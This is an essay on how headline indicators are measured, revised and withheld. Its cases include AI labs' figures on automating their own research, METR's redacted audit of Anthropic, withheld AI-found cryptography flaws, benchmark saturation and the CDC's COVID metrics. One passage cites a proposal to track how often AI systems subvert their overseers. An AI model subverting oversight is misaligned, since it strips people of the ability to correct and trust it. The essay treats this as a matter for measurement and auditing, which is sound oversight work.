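On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published estimates of its own agents' performance in *Research acceleration* (2026). Of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated share rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

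The 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to hand over. It does not mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research, because the calculation leaves out everything the researchers kept for themselves. In a simplified form,

success rate = Σ (share of delegated tasks of each type × success rate on that type).

The overall success rate can rise because agents improve or because researchers delegate different work. Between August 1 and October 18, OpenAI put agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. If those were the only two types of task and monitoring made up a fifth of them, the overall rate would be about 36%. If researchers delegated more monitoring and its share rose to two fifths, the overall rate would be about 47% with no improvement in the agents.

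OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, and it used an updated method for the comparison. Outsiders cannot separate the two effects without the number of tasks of each type in each month. They also cannot inspect the tasks to check whether the estimates of human time are reasonable, or whether an agent's "success" would satisfy another researcher. METR's time horizon has problems with human times too, but METR describes its tasks and has published some of them.

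Other numbers in the report are easier to misread. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. This figure measures running time, and a researcher can run many agents at once on work that turns out to be useless. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the same point about an earlier figure of 3.1, or 24.8 hours of agent running time per eight-hour human workday. The median value of agent use was $2,400 per researcher per day in October, 62% higher than in September, but it can rise just because staff switch to a more expensive model.

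Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take a human, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate, not a share of work, so the higher figure doesn't mean that OpenAI has automated more of its research than Anthropic.

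These companies have reasons to report either a high number, which may impress investors, or a low one, which may calm regulators, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the unflattering 25% and for proposing that all AI labs publish indicators of this kind, but it gave no date for its next update.

### An outside assessment with most of the evidence removed

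METR has come closest to checking such claims from inside a company. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

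METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but it ran no controlled experiment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

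METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and its stated reason was that the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and the report includes a table of the evidence METR could and could not discuss.

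The value of such access is clearest where the public and private versions of a claim differ. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left readers with a stronger impression of safety than the company's own staff had.

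In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that time too, but only because of evidence from outside the report, and judged that the company's own evidence did not support it.

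One miscounted answer mattered because the survey was small and Anthropic was using it to argue that a catastrophe was very unlikely. Readers of the public summary could not have found the error. As with New York's nursing homes, finding it took somebody with access to the underlying data, in this case the individual answers.

### Withheld cryptography findings

Companies sometimes have a much better reason to withhold results than protecting their reputation or their lead. On December 2, 2026, three US federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). One of the three was the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government communications.

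The companies responded to public alarm with a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on December 5. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

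The security case for secrecy is strong, because disclosure carries a danger that publishing New York's nursing-home deaths did not. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a quick software patch cannot remove them. Organisations have to replace the affected methods, and even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, do not expect to finish before the first half of 2027. Until then, a capable attacker might need only the name of an affected algorithm to know where to look.

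Secrecy still leaves the public dependent on descriptions it cannot check. The joint notice of December 2 reported no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA issued its own notice the same day calling the discoveries "a significant threat", The Rupture Brief reports. Both could be true if the danger is serious but not immediate. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices and that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

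The companies are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries. Dates might help a rival work out which models made them, or how soon others could do the same. But outsiders need the dates to measure how fast this ability is growing and to check whether the companies reported the weaknesses as promptly as they say. As a compromise, each company could give an auditor a dated account of every finding, which the auditor would publish once the affected systems had been replaced. Without such a record, any public chart of AI's skill at breaking codes will be missing its most important data points, possibly for good.

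### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI in general). The agreement includes a role for outside auditors. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary and as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

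On December 3, the companies and the administration set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Reviews by company boards are also due in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The accord remains nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

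None of the four deadlines is for publishing what the auditors find. If auditors report only to the company, the public would learn only that an audit had taken place, though the auditors could still correct mistakes such as the miscounted survey answer, and a board may act on a critical audit. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, since companies must choose auditors a month before the standards for controls are due.

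The accord could develop as financial auditing has, though this is an inference. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. Regulators limit this conflict by licensing auditors, setting common accounting rules and requiring listed companies to publish the auditor's opinion. METR's work suggests that a modest version of these safeguards is already possible for AI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. The accord could require every audit to include that statement or admit that it would be untrue.

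### Are companies best placed to measure automated research?

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, argue that AI companies are best placed to track how far AI is automating their research, and that outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be far less reliable. This is hard to dispute, because a company has its agents' logs, its experiment records and the researchers themselves. Kinniment and colleagues measured relevant abilities from outside, but they tested public models, and such tests do not show how much work a company gives a model.

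Yet the same RAND report recommends that models' capabilities be tested mainly outside the companies. It also suggests that governments revise their plans if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Because the trigger would rely on the companies' own measure, a company at 48% would have an incentive to interpret "substantially" narrowly. According to Sarma and colleagues, another obstacle is that no company wants to be the first to share such numbers while its competitors withhold theirs. They suggest common standards, set through an industry agreement or by the government.

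Having the best data does not justify controlling the definition or the decision to publish. New York's health department was best placed to count nursing-home deaths, and it did collect the data. The problem was that the governor's office could then decide which total the public saw. A company could do the measuring while an outside body set the definitions in advance and checked a random sample of the underlying records. For OpenAI's 46% figure, an auditor could read a few hundred delegated tasks, judge independently how long each would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded, and recalculate the March and October rates using the same mix of tasks for both months. OpenAI would not have to publish the tasks.

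*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a division. Companies would track measures such as how researchers spend their time, how the company allocates computing power, and how often AI systems subvert the people overseeing them. Governments would set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive of these measures, possibly as industry-wide totals. Outside groups would estimate what they can from public sources, such as the number of researchers a company employs. The paper recommends using several measures together because none tracks automation perfectly.

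Industry totals would protect trade secrets, but with so few leading companies they could hide large differences between them. If one company had automated 60% of its research and four others 10% each, the simple average would be 20%. Confidential reports also let the government decide what the public learns, and the pandemic gives little reason to rely on that alone. At a minimum, companies could publish a few agreed figures on fixed dates and note any change in method, so that readers would notice if a figure was missing.

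## Replacing an indicator that has stopped working

When a headline indicator no longer measures what it was meant to, its publisher can keep it, revise it or replace it. Keeping it preserves a long, familiar series, but one that now misleads readers. Revising it, by correcting errors or changing thresholds, keeps the name but makes old and new values hard to compare. Replacing it may describe the present better, but it breaks the series, and readers may suspect that the publisher switched because the old number had become inconvenient.

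### The CDC's two rating systems

In September 2020, the CDC began rating "community transmission" in US counties by new cases and test positivity over the previous seven days. If the two measures gave different ratings, the CDC told counties to use the higher one.

| Transmission rating | Weekly cases per 100,000 people | Test positivity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–9 | Below 5% |
| Moderate | 10–49 | 5–7.9% |
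| Substantial | 50–99 | 8–9.9% |
| High | 100 or more | 10% or more |

The CDC advised people in counties with substantial or high transmission to wear masks in indoor public places. On February 25, 2022, it began basing this advice on a new rating, the "community level". Its *Indicators for Monitoring COVID-19 Community Levels and Making Public Health Recommendations* (2022) gives the criteria, which depend mainly on weekly hospital admissions per 100,000 people and the share of staffed beds that COVID-19 patients occupy.

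| Weekly cases per 100,000 | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | Under 10 admissions and under 10% of beds | 10–19.9 admissions or 10–14.9% of beds | 20 or more admissions or at least 15% of beds |
| 200 or more | Not possible | Under 10 admissions and under 10% of beds | 10 or more admissions or at least 10% of beds |

The new guidance advised everyone to wear a mask only in counties with a high community level. Kaplan (2022) reported in the Los Angeles Times that 95% of counties had substantial or high transmission on the morning of the change. By the evening, masks were optional in 63% of counties, and the other 37.3% had a high community level.

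Conditions had really improved that month, but infections had not fallen during the day the criteria changed. At that day's briefing, officials said that only about a third of counties would have been rated low or medium a week earlier under the new criteria (CDC 2022). So under the new criteria, the share rated high fell from about two thirds to 37.3% in a week, and the rest of the apparent change came from the switch in criteria.

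The CDC's *Indicators for Monitoring COVID-19 Community Levels* (2022), a set of slides released the same day, applies both systems to five earlier dates.

| Date | Substantial or high transmission | High transmission | High community level |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 30, 2021 | 68.8% | 40.5% | 10.6% |
| July 30, 2021 | 79.5% | 61.3% | 30.1% |
| September 3, 2021 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 79.6% |
| November 5, 2021 | 88.0% | 71.2% | 40.1% |
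| January 15, 2022 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 96.5% |

The agency's main reason was that vaccines and earlier infections had made severe illness less likely, so the same number of cases put less strain on hospitals. Home tests had also made positivity less useful. Germany had already moved to a hospital-based indicator in November 2021.

The CDC also compared how well the two systems predicted severe outcomes three weeks later. It took pairs of counties with different ratings and calculated how often the one with the higher rating later had the worse outcome. Guessing would score 0.5. For hospital admissions and bed use, the old ratings averaged 0.65 to 0.69 and the new ones 0.71 to 0.80. For deaths, the old ratings averaged 0.60 to 0.61 and the new ones 0.63 to 0.65.

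The hospital results are less impressive than they look, because a county with full wards today will probably still have full wards in three weeks. Deaths are a fairer test, and the improvement in predicting them was small. The CDC had also chosen the new thresholds using the same data, from March 2021 to January 2022, which tends to make the new system look better than it is.

### The objection that hospital figures warn too late

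Alyssa Bilinski, who models infectious diseases at Brown University, warned in Science News' *How to interpret the CDC's new mask guidelines* that states might not respond to a surge until many people were severely ill. People tend to be sick for a week or more before they go to hospital. She and Joshua Salomon of Stanford University calculated that US deaths would exceed 1,000 a day before the CDC recommended more protection, according to a post by Salomon quoted in *The U.S. is in a sixth COVID wave* (Prater, 2022).

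Later data suggest that the hospital figures themselves were not especially slow. In *Correlations and Timeliness of COVID-19 Surveillance Data Sources and Indicators*, Scobie, Panaggio and colleagues (2023) found that from April 2022 to March 2023, admissions lagged only one day behind cases and four days behind test positivity. These are minimum lags, because the study used data that had since been filled in. Case reports were also delayed, which probably helped narrow the gap between cases and admissions.

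The higher thresholds could delay a warning for much longer. Under the old system, mask advice began at 50 weekly cases per 100,000 people, or earlier if positivity reached 8%. The CDC estimated that 100 cases corresponded to 6 to 10 admissions, so a typical county would reach the new high level at about 200 cases. If cases double every ten days, they take 20 days to go from 50 to 200. According to the slides, the new system would have rated 49.6% of counties low on July 30, 2021, as the Delta variant was spreading, and 79.6% high five weeks later.

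Both systems stayed in use because the CDC told healthcare facilities to keep using transmission ratings. By March 10, 2022, more than 98% of Americans lived in places with a low or medium community level, according to the CDC (2022). A week later, CNN (2022) reported that more than half of counties still had substantial or high transmission. In May, there were over 90,000 confirmed cases a day, and hospitalisations had risen 20% in two weeks. The transmission map was mostly red, but the community-level map was mostly green. Jonathan Reiner, a professor of medicine, accused the CDC of "gaslighting" the country.

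The green map was a fairly good guide to deaths that spring. In *Adaptive metrics for an evolving pandemic*, Bilinski, Salomon and Hatfield (2023) measured how often a state's death rate three weeks later exceeded two per 100,000 people a week, which is close to 1,000 deaths a day nationally. Weighted by population, the share of weeks when this happened fell from 61% in the first quarter of 2022 to 3% in the second. But the map was a poor guide to the chance of catching the virus, which many people wanted to know. The similar names, "community transmission" and "community level", made the two measures easy to confuse.

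### Moving the threshold and keeping the goal

Bilinski and colleagues also proposed a way to repair such ratings. They keep the definition of the outcome officials want to avoid fixed, such as more than one death per 100,000 people a week. Every week, a statistical model uses recent data to estimate how likely that outcome is three weeks after a given number of hospital admissions. If a new variant is milder, the number of admissions that triggers a warning gradually rises.

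Officials must also decide how much worse it is to miss a dangerous wave than to raise a false alarm. If a missed wave is w times as bad, the best rule is to warn when the estimated probability of the outcome exceeds

1 / (1 + w).

Suppose a county has a 40% chance of high deaths. An official who considers a false alarm as bad as a missed wave would wait, because the cutoff for a warning is 50%. If she considered a missed wave twice as bad, the cutoff would be 33% and she would issue a warning. The CDC's fixed thresholds involved the same judgement, but the agency never said how it weighted the two errors.

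This method predicted deaths and intensive care use better than fixed thresholds did, and admissions alone worked about as well as admissions, cases and bed use together. However, the model needs outcome data from three weeks after each reading, so it adapts slowly to a sudden change. Frequent changes to the threshold could also look like "moving the goalposts", a concern the paper raises about any revision. Publishing the updating rule in advance would help, since outsiders could then check that officials had followed it.

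### FrontierMath reaches its ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show progress or differences between them. The CDC's transmission ratings had a similar problem (this comparison is an inference) in January 2022, when 99.6% of counties were in the top category. METR's first task suite also became too easy for measuring the best models' time horizons.

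FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems, went from very hard to saturated in little more than a year. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 has research-level problems, some of which would take a specialist several days. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

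Epoch had to repair the test between those scores. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, Epoch released a second version on June 12. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, together 42% of the original set. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43.

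Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the revision, while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Part of such a rise can come from the revision itself, without any new ability in the models. A model that had solved 20 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4 and failed the seven that Epoch removed would go from 42% to 49%. Correcting the answers can also raise scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions a misstated sample problem for which several models had given the right answer to the question as written.

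The revision accounts for very little of the climb from 5% to 97.6%. Even if the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 had been impossible to score on, 5% on the whole tier would have been only about 8% on the sound problems.

The test became saturated mainly because the models became much better at mathematics. Early access to the problems could also have raised OpenAI's score, since OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48. But GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems that remained (97.6%). At least 13 of those 41 must have come from the 20 that Epoch had withheld from OpenAI, and GPT-6 Astra missed at most one of them. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 solved 36 of the 41 (87.8%), according to a table from OpenAI's announcement that Vellum reproduces.

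Correcting the benchmark's errors kept it useful for only about three more months. If Epoch kept Tier 4 as its main indicator, the score could rise by at most one more problem, and AI progress in mathematics would seem to have stopped.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's index avoids this by combining many benchmarks on a single scale, so that new tests can take over as old ones saturate. The method needs overlap, meaning that some models have taken both the old tests and the new ones. A statistical procedure then finds an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test that together best match all the scores. In a simplified form,

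ability − difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score)).

A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals the model's ability, 90% if its ability is 2.2 above the difficulty, and 10% if it is 2.2 below. The full method also estimates how sharply each test separates strong models from weak ones.

In the invented example below, Model 1 is old and nobody has run it on the new test, while Model 3 is so strong that nobody has run it on the old test.

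| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | Not tested |
| Model 2 | 90% | 10% |
| Model 3 | Not tested | 50% |

If the old test's difficulty is set at 0, Model 1's ability is 0 because it scored 50% on that test, and Model 2's ability is 2.2 because it scored 90%. Model 2 scored 10% on the new test, so the new test's difficulty is 2.2 above Model 2's ability, or 4.4. Model 3 scored 50% on the new test, so its ability is also 4.4.

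Models 1 and 3 never took the same test, but we can now compare them. The formula predicts that Model 3 would score about 99% on the old test. Scores on that test rise by 40 percentage points from Model 1 to Model 2 but only nine from Model 2 to Model 3, although both steps are the same size on the ability scale.

This calculation depends entirely on Model 2. If poor elicitation lowered its score on the new test from 20% to 10%, the test's true difficulty is 3.6, and Model 3's ability is 3.6 instead of 4.4. When many models have taken both tests, such errors partly cancel out. Epoch's corrected version of FrontierMath was in effect a new test, so it required the same care. Epoch reran selected older models on it and kept the old version's page online.

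A saturated test contributes little to an index of this kind. A score of 40 out of 41 puts a model's ability 3.7 above the test's difficulty, and a perfect score would make the estimate infinite. The index can measure the best models only if its maintainers keep adding tests that those models partly fail.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, set a record score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). About a week later, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a five-point gain would take a little over four months, but this one came about two months after GPT-6 Astra's results. New records come in jumps, so one faster gain is not enough to establish a new rate.

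A point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of harm. The scale is a convention, and in the example, abilities of 100, 122 and 144 would fit the scores just as well as 0, 2.2 and 4.4. Epoch set its scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A five-point gain might come entirely from better mathematics, or it might include the last piece of knowledge a novice needs to make a dangerous pathogen. Two models with the same score can also differ in their safeguards and number of users, which the index doesn't measure.

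The CDC could compare its ratings with deaths three weeks later, but nobody has a similar record of AI harms for calibrating the index. A law that took effect when the index reached 180 points would therefore depend on a number with no known relation to danger.

### Conditions for a sound replacement

A publisher should run the old and new indicators together long enough to see how they differ both when the situation is getting worse and when it is improving. The CDC did this well at its next change, in May 2023, when it replaced community levels with a rating based on hospital admissions alone. Scobie and colleagues first compared the two across 3,220 counties over 13 months and found that they agreed more than 99% of the time. Whenever they disagreed, the old rating was higher. The close agreement was unsurprising, because admissions had largely determined the old rating and the thresholds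 were the same. The equivalent for benchmarks is to run weak, middling and strong models on both tests before dropping the old one.

The publisher should also decide in advance what would make it switch indicators. The CDC changed its ratings in 2022, a few weeks after many governors had announced plans to end mask rules, and a reporter asked whether the agency was following their lead. Rochelle Walensky, its director, replied that it had been thinking about the change for some time. That may well be true, but a rule for switching, published the previous autumn, would have been better evidence of it. A benchmark publisher could promise, for example, to start testing a successor when the best score passes 80%, and to retire the old test once it has scored ten models on both.

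Whoever replaces an indicator should also publish the reason for the change and say what the new indicator is for. The CDC explained why it had rejected several alternatives. Deaths came too late and were too few in small counties, and data on emergency visits covered only 71% of emergency departments. But it did not say what death rate it was prepared to accept before advising masks, so Bilinski and Salomon had to work it out. The new levels also did not account for long COVID in people who had never been in hospital. Anyone worried about that still needed the transmission map, which is a good reason to keep publishing an old indicator after it is no longer the main one.

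## Measures that do not rely on voluntary testing or reporting

Both CDC rating systems depended on people getting tested or hospitals sending reports. Making reporting compulsory helped, but slowly. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani, two forecasters at Carnegie Mellon University, write in *Epidemic tracking and forecasting* (2021) that the US government required dozens of figures from about 6,000 overstretched hospitals, and that it took until December 2020 for nearly all of them to comply.

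Three measures largely avoided this weakness. Researchers tested people picked at random, counted deaths from every cause, or looked for the virus in sewage.

### Random-sample surveys

England had two of the largest random surveys. For REACT-1, researchers at Imperial College London and the polling company Ipsos wrote to people chosen at random from the list of patients registered with a family doctor, which covers nearly everyone. Those who agreed to take part swabbed their own nose and throat and sent off the swab. The team repeated this about once a month with a new group of people, for 19 rounds from May 2020 to March 2022 (Elliott, Whitaker and colleagues, 2023, *Design and Implementation of a National SARS-CoV-2 Monitoring Program in England*).

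REACT-1's random invitations matter because ordinary testing attracts people who feel ill. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 are infected, and 20% of them take an ordinary test, compared with 1% of everyone else. Of the 119 tests taken, 20 (17%) are positive, although only 1% of the town is infected. *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework* (Nicholson, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) used REACT-1 to estimate how much likelier infected people were to get tested in each region of England. It then used those estimates to correct the ordinary test results for each local area, where REACT-1 alone had too few swabs to be precise.

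Low response rates weakened these surveys. *Strategies to Increase Response Rate and Reduce Nonresponse Bias* (Atchison, Gilby and colleagues, 2025) reports that REACT-1 sent out 14.0 million invitations and got back 2.5 million valid swabs, a response rate of 17.9%. The rate fell from 30.5% in the first round, during lockdown, to 11.7% by the summer of 2021. Young people, men, ethnic minorities and people in poor areas were less likely to take part.

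Statisticians can give more weight to the groups that reply least, but this fails if, for example, the young men who reply have a different infection rate from those who don't. The REACT-1 team thought its survey was probably still underestimating infections. If 2% of people are infected, and 9% of infected people reply compared with 12% of everyone else, about 1.5% of respondents will be infected. If this bias stayed the same over time, it would hardly affect the trend.

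In a randomised experiment, offering people aged 18 to 22 a £30 voucher raised the share who returned a swab from 3.4% to 18.2%. Changing the letters and text messages made little difference.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) instead followed the same households over time. It asked everyone aged two or older in each household for a swab every week for a month and then monthly. According to the University of Oxford's *COVID-19 Infection Survey*, more than 535,000 people took part between April 2020 and March 2023, and at its peak the survey tested about 179,000 people a fortnight. It left out hospitals, care homes, student halls and prisons. *Employment outcomes of people with Long Covid symptoms*, which used the survey's data, reports that as many as 51% of invited households joined at first, when the ONS was contacting people who had answered earlier government surveys, but only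 12% joined once the ONS sampled from address lists.

The ONS put the survey's direct cost at £988.5 million in reply to a freedom of information request. That is about £1,850 per participant, although each gave many swabs and some also gave blood. REACT-1 spent £26 to recruit each participant, excluding laboratory costs, according to *Responsive population-based cohorts as platforms for characterising pathogen- and population-level infection dynamics*.

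The government nevertheless ended REACT-1, the cheaper survey, first. Asked in Parliament in March 2022 why its funding was ending, the health minister Maggie Throup replied that the country had entered a new phase of living with the virus and would keep monitoring it through other studies (Throup, 2022, *Contact Tracing*). A year later, the government paused the ONS survey too. Steven Riley, who had worked on REACT-1 and by then led data at UKHSA, said surveillance had to remain "proportionate and cost effective". One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that REACT-1 had cost about a tenth as much per participant as the ONS survey, and suggested that the government might have dropped it because it covered only England.

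### Excess mortality

Excess mortality requires no swabs at all:

excess deaths = actual deaths − expected deaths.

If a country expected 100 deaths and had 140, it had 40 excess deaths, or 40% more than expected. Nobody has to decide what killed each person, so disputes about 28-day limits or narrow definitions of a COVID-19 death do not affect the result. The figure also includes people who died because hospitals were too full to treat them, and it is lower if lockdowns prevented other deaths, such as from road accidents.

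Excess deaths are hard to measure because nobody can observe the expected number of deaths, known as the baseline. Suppose a country had 100,000 deaths in 2015 and 2,000 more each year, reaching 108,000 in 2019, and then had 120,000 in 2020. If the baseline is the average of the previous five years, 104,000, there were 16,000 excess deaths. If the baseline follows the trend to 110,000, there were 10,000. *Sensitivity Analysis of Excess Mortality due to the COVID‐19 Pandemic* compared several baselines and found that those that allowed for trends gave similar estimates. The simple average gave higher excess mortality than the others in Italy, Poland and the United States, and lower in Sweden, Israel and Norway.

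The WHO estimated that there were 14.83 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, with a 95% range of 13.23 to 16.58 million. Countries had reported only 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths. According to *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022), only 100 of the 194 member states had monthly national death figures, including just six of the 47 in the WHO's Africa region. For countries with no usable figures, the researchers predicted deaths with a statistical model whose inputs included each country's reported COVID-19 death rate and test positivity. The excess mortality estimates for those countries therefore still depend partly on the testing and reporting they are supposed to bypass.

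*Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* gave a rival estimate of 18.2 million excess deaths, with a range of 17.1 to 19.6 million. The two ranges do not overlap, so at least one was too narrow. But both estimates were around three times the deaths that countries had reported.

### The German correction

The WHO first put Germany's excess deaths at 195,000, which surprised many experts. Its team had scaled up the German figures for 2016 to 2018 because it thought they were incomplete, but not the figure for 2019, so deaths seemed to dip that year. The model's flexible curve, called a spline, followed the dip and predicted too few deaths for 2020 and 2021, which made the estimate of excess deaths too high.

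"Almost straight away, we realized there was a problem," said Jon Wakefield, who worked on the model, as quoted by the University of Washington. The team went back to the original figures and fitted a straight line, which lowered Germany's estimate by 37%, to 122,000, and raised Sweden's by 19%. Ferenci (2023), in *Comparing methods to predict baseline mortality for excess mortality calculations*, later tried to reproduce the German error with simulated death figures, so that the correct baseline was known.

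Germany has excellent death records, so missing data cannot explain the mistake. The original 95% range was 161,000 to 229,000, and the corrected range was 101,000 to 143,000. Such a range covers uncertainty within a model, but not the possibility that the model is wrong.

### India's objection

The WHO estimated that India had 4.74 million excess deaths (range 3.31 to 6.45 million), nearly a third of the world total. The team had death figures for only 17 of India's 36 states and territories, and assumed that those 17 accounted for the same share of national deaths as before the pandemic.

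The Government of India (2022) told the UN Statistical Commission in February 2022 that it did not endorse the WHO's method for estimating excess mortality, which it called "one size fits all", and asked the WHO not to publish the estimates. When the WHO published them in May, the Press Information Bureau's *Excess Mortality Estimates by WHO* (2022) objected to the use of mathematical models when India had "authentic data". IndiaSpend's *India's Objections To WHO COVID-19 Mortality Estimates Are Misleading, Experts Say* reports the WHO side's reply that India's estimate came from actual monthly death figures, which journalists had helped to obtain, and not from the model for countries without data.

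India published its own registered deaths for 2021 only in May 2025. Rediff (2025) gives the totals.

| Year | Registered deaths in India |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 6.95 million |
| 2019 | 7.64 million |
| 2020 | 8.11 million |
| 2021 | 10.2 million |
| 2022 | 8.65 million |

Registered deaths in India rose by 10% between 2018 and 2019, probably in large part because more families were registering deaths. This makes it very uncertain how many deaths would have been registered in 2021 without the pandemic. If the total had stayed at its 2019 level, there were about 2.6 million excess deaths in 2021. If it had kept rising by 690,000 a year, there were about 1.2 million. *India's True COVID-19 Death Toll in 2021* (2025) estimates 2.3 million, about seven times the 335,000 COVID-19 deaths India reported that year.

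The new figures support the WHO's main point that India's official toll was too low, because even the lowest of these estimates is more than three times that toll. They also give India's government some support on the size of the WHO's estimate. Registered deaths in 2020 and 2021 exceeded the 2019 level by about three million in total, which is slightly below the bottom of the WHO's range. Unregistered deaths could explain the gap. The India Forum (2025) notes that every estimate from the previous four years had put India's pandemic deaths at many times the official number.

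### How the US health department graded its data

In March 2022, ASPE, an office of the US health department, compared the quality of five kinds of federal COVID-19 data. *Quality of Federal COVID-19 Data* (2022) ranked death data from death certificates first and testing data last.

| | Testing | Cases | Hospitalisations | Deaths | Vaccinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
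| Timeliness | Met | Met | Met | Partly | Met |
| Detail | Not met | Not met | Partly | Met | Not met |
| Accuracy | Not met | Partly | Met | Met | Partly |
| Consistency | Partly | Partly | Met | Partly | Partly |
| Credibility | Partly | Partly | Partly | Met | Not met |

The scores alone do not produce that ranking, because deaths tied with hospitalisations (both met four criteria and partly met two) and testing tied with vaccinations. ASPE put deaths first because death certificates are nearly complete and record age, sex and race. It put testing last because many test results, especially from home tests, never reached the government, and those that did rarely included these details.

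Only the death data did not fully meet the standard for timeliness. Final death-certificate data took about eight weeks to reach the CDC, which is too slow to warn of a new wave.

### Wastewater

People infected with the coronavirus shed its genetic material, mostly in their faeces. A laboratory can detect this material in a sample from a sewage works. One sample covers everyone whose drains lead there, including people who have no symptoms or would never take a test, and it costs far less than a survey.

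A rough formula shows why the results are hard to compare between places:

concentration = infected people × virus shed per person × share that survives the journey / volume of water.

If two towns each have 1,000 infected people, but heavy rain doubles the flow through one town's sewers, that town's wastewater reading will be half the other's. Laboratories can correct for flow if they measure it. They have more difficulty correcting for genetic material breaking down in long pipes, for commuters, or for a new variant that makes people shed more or less virus.

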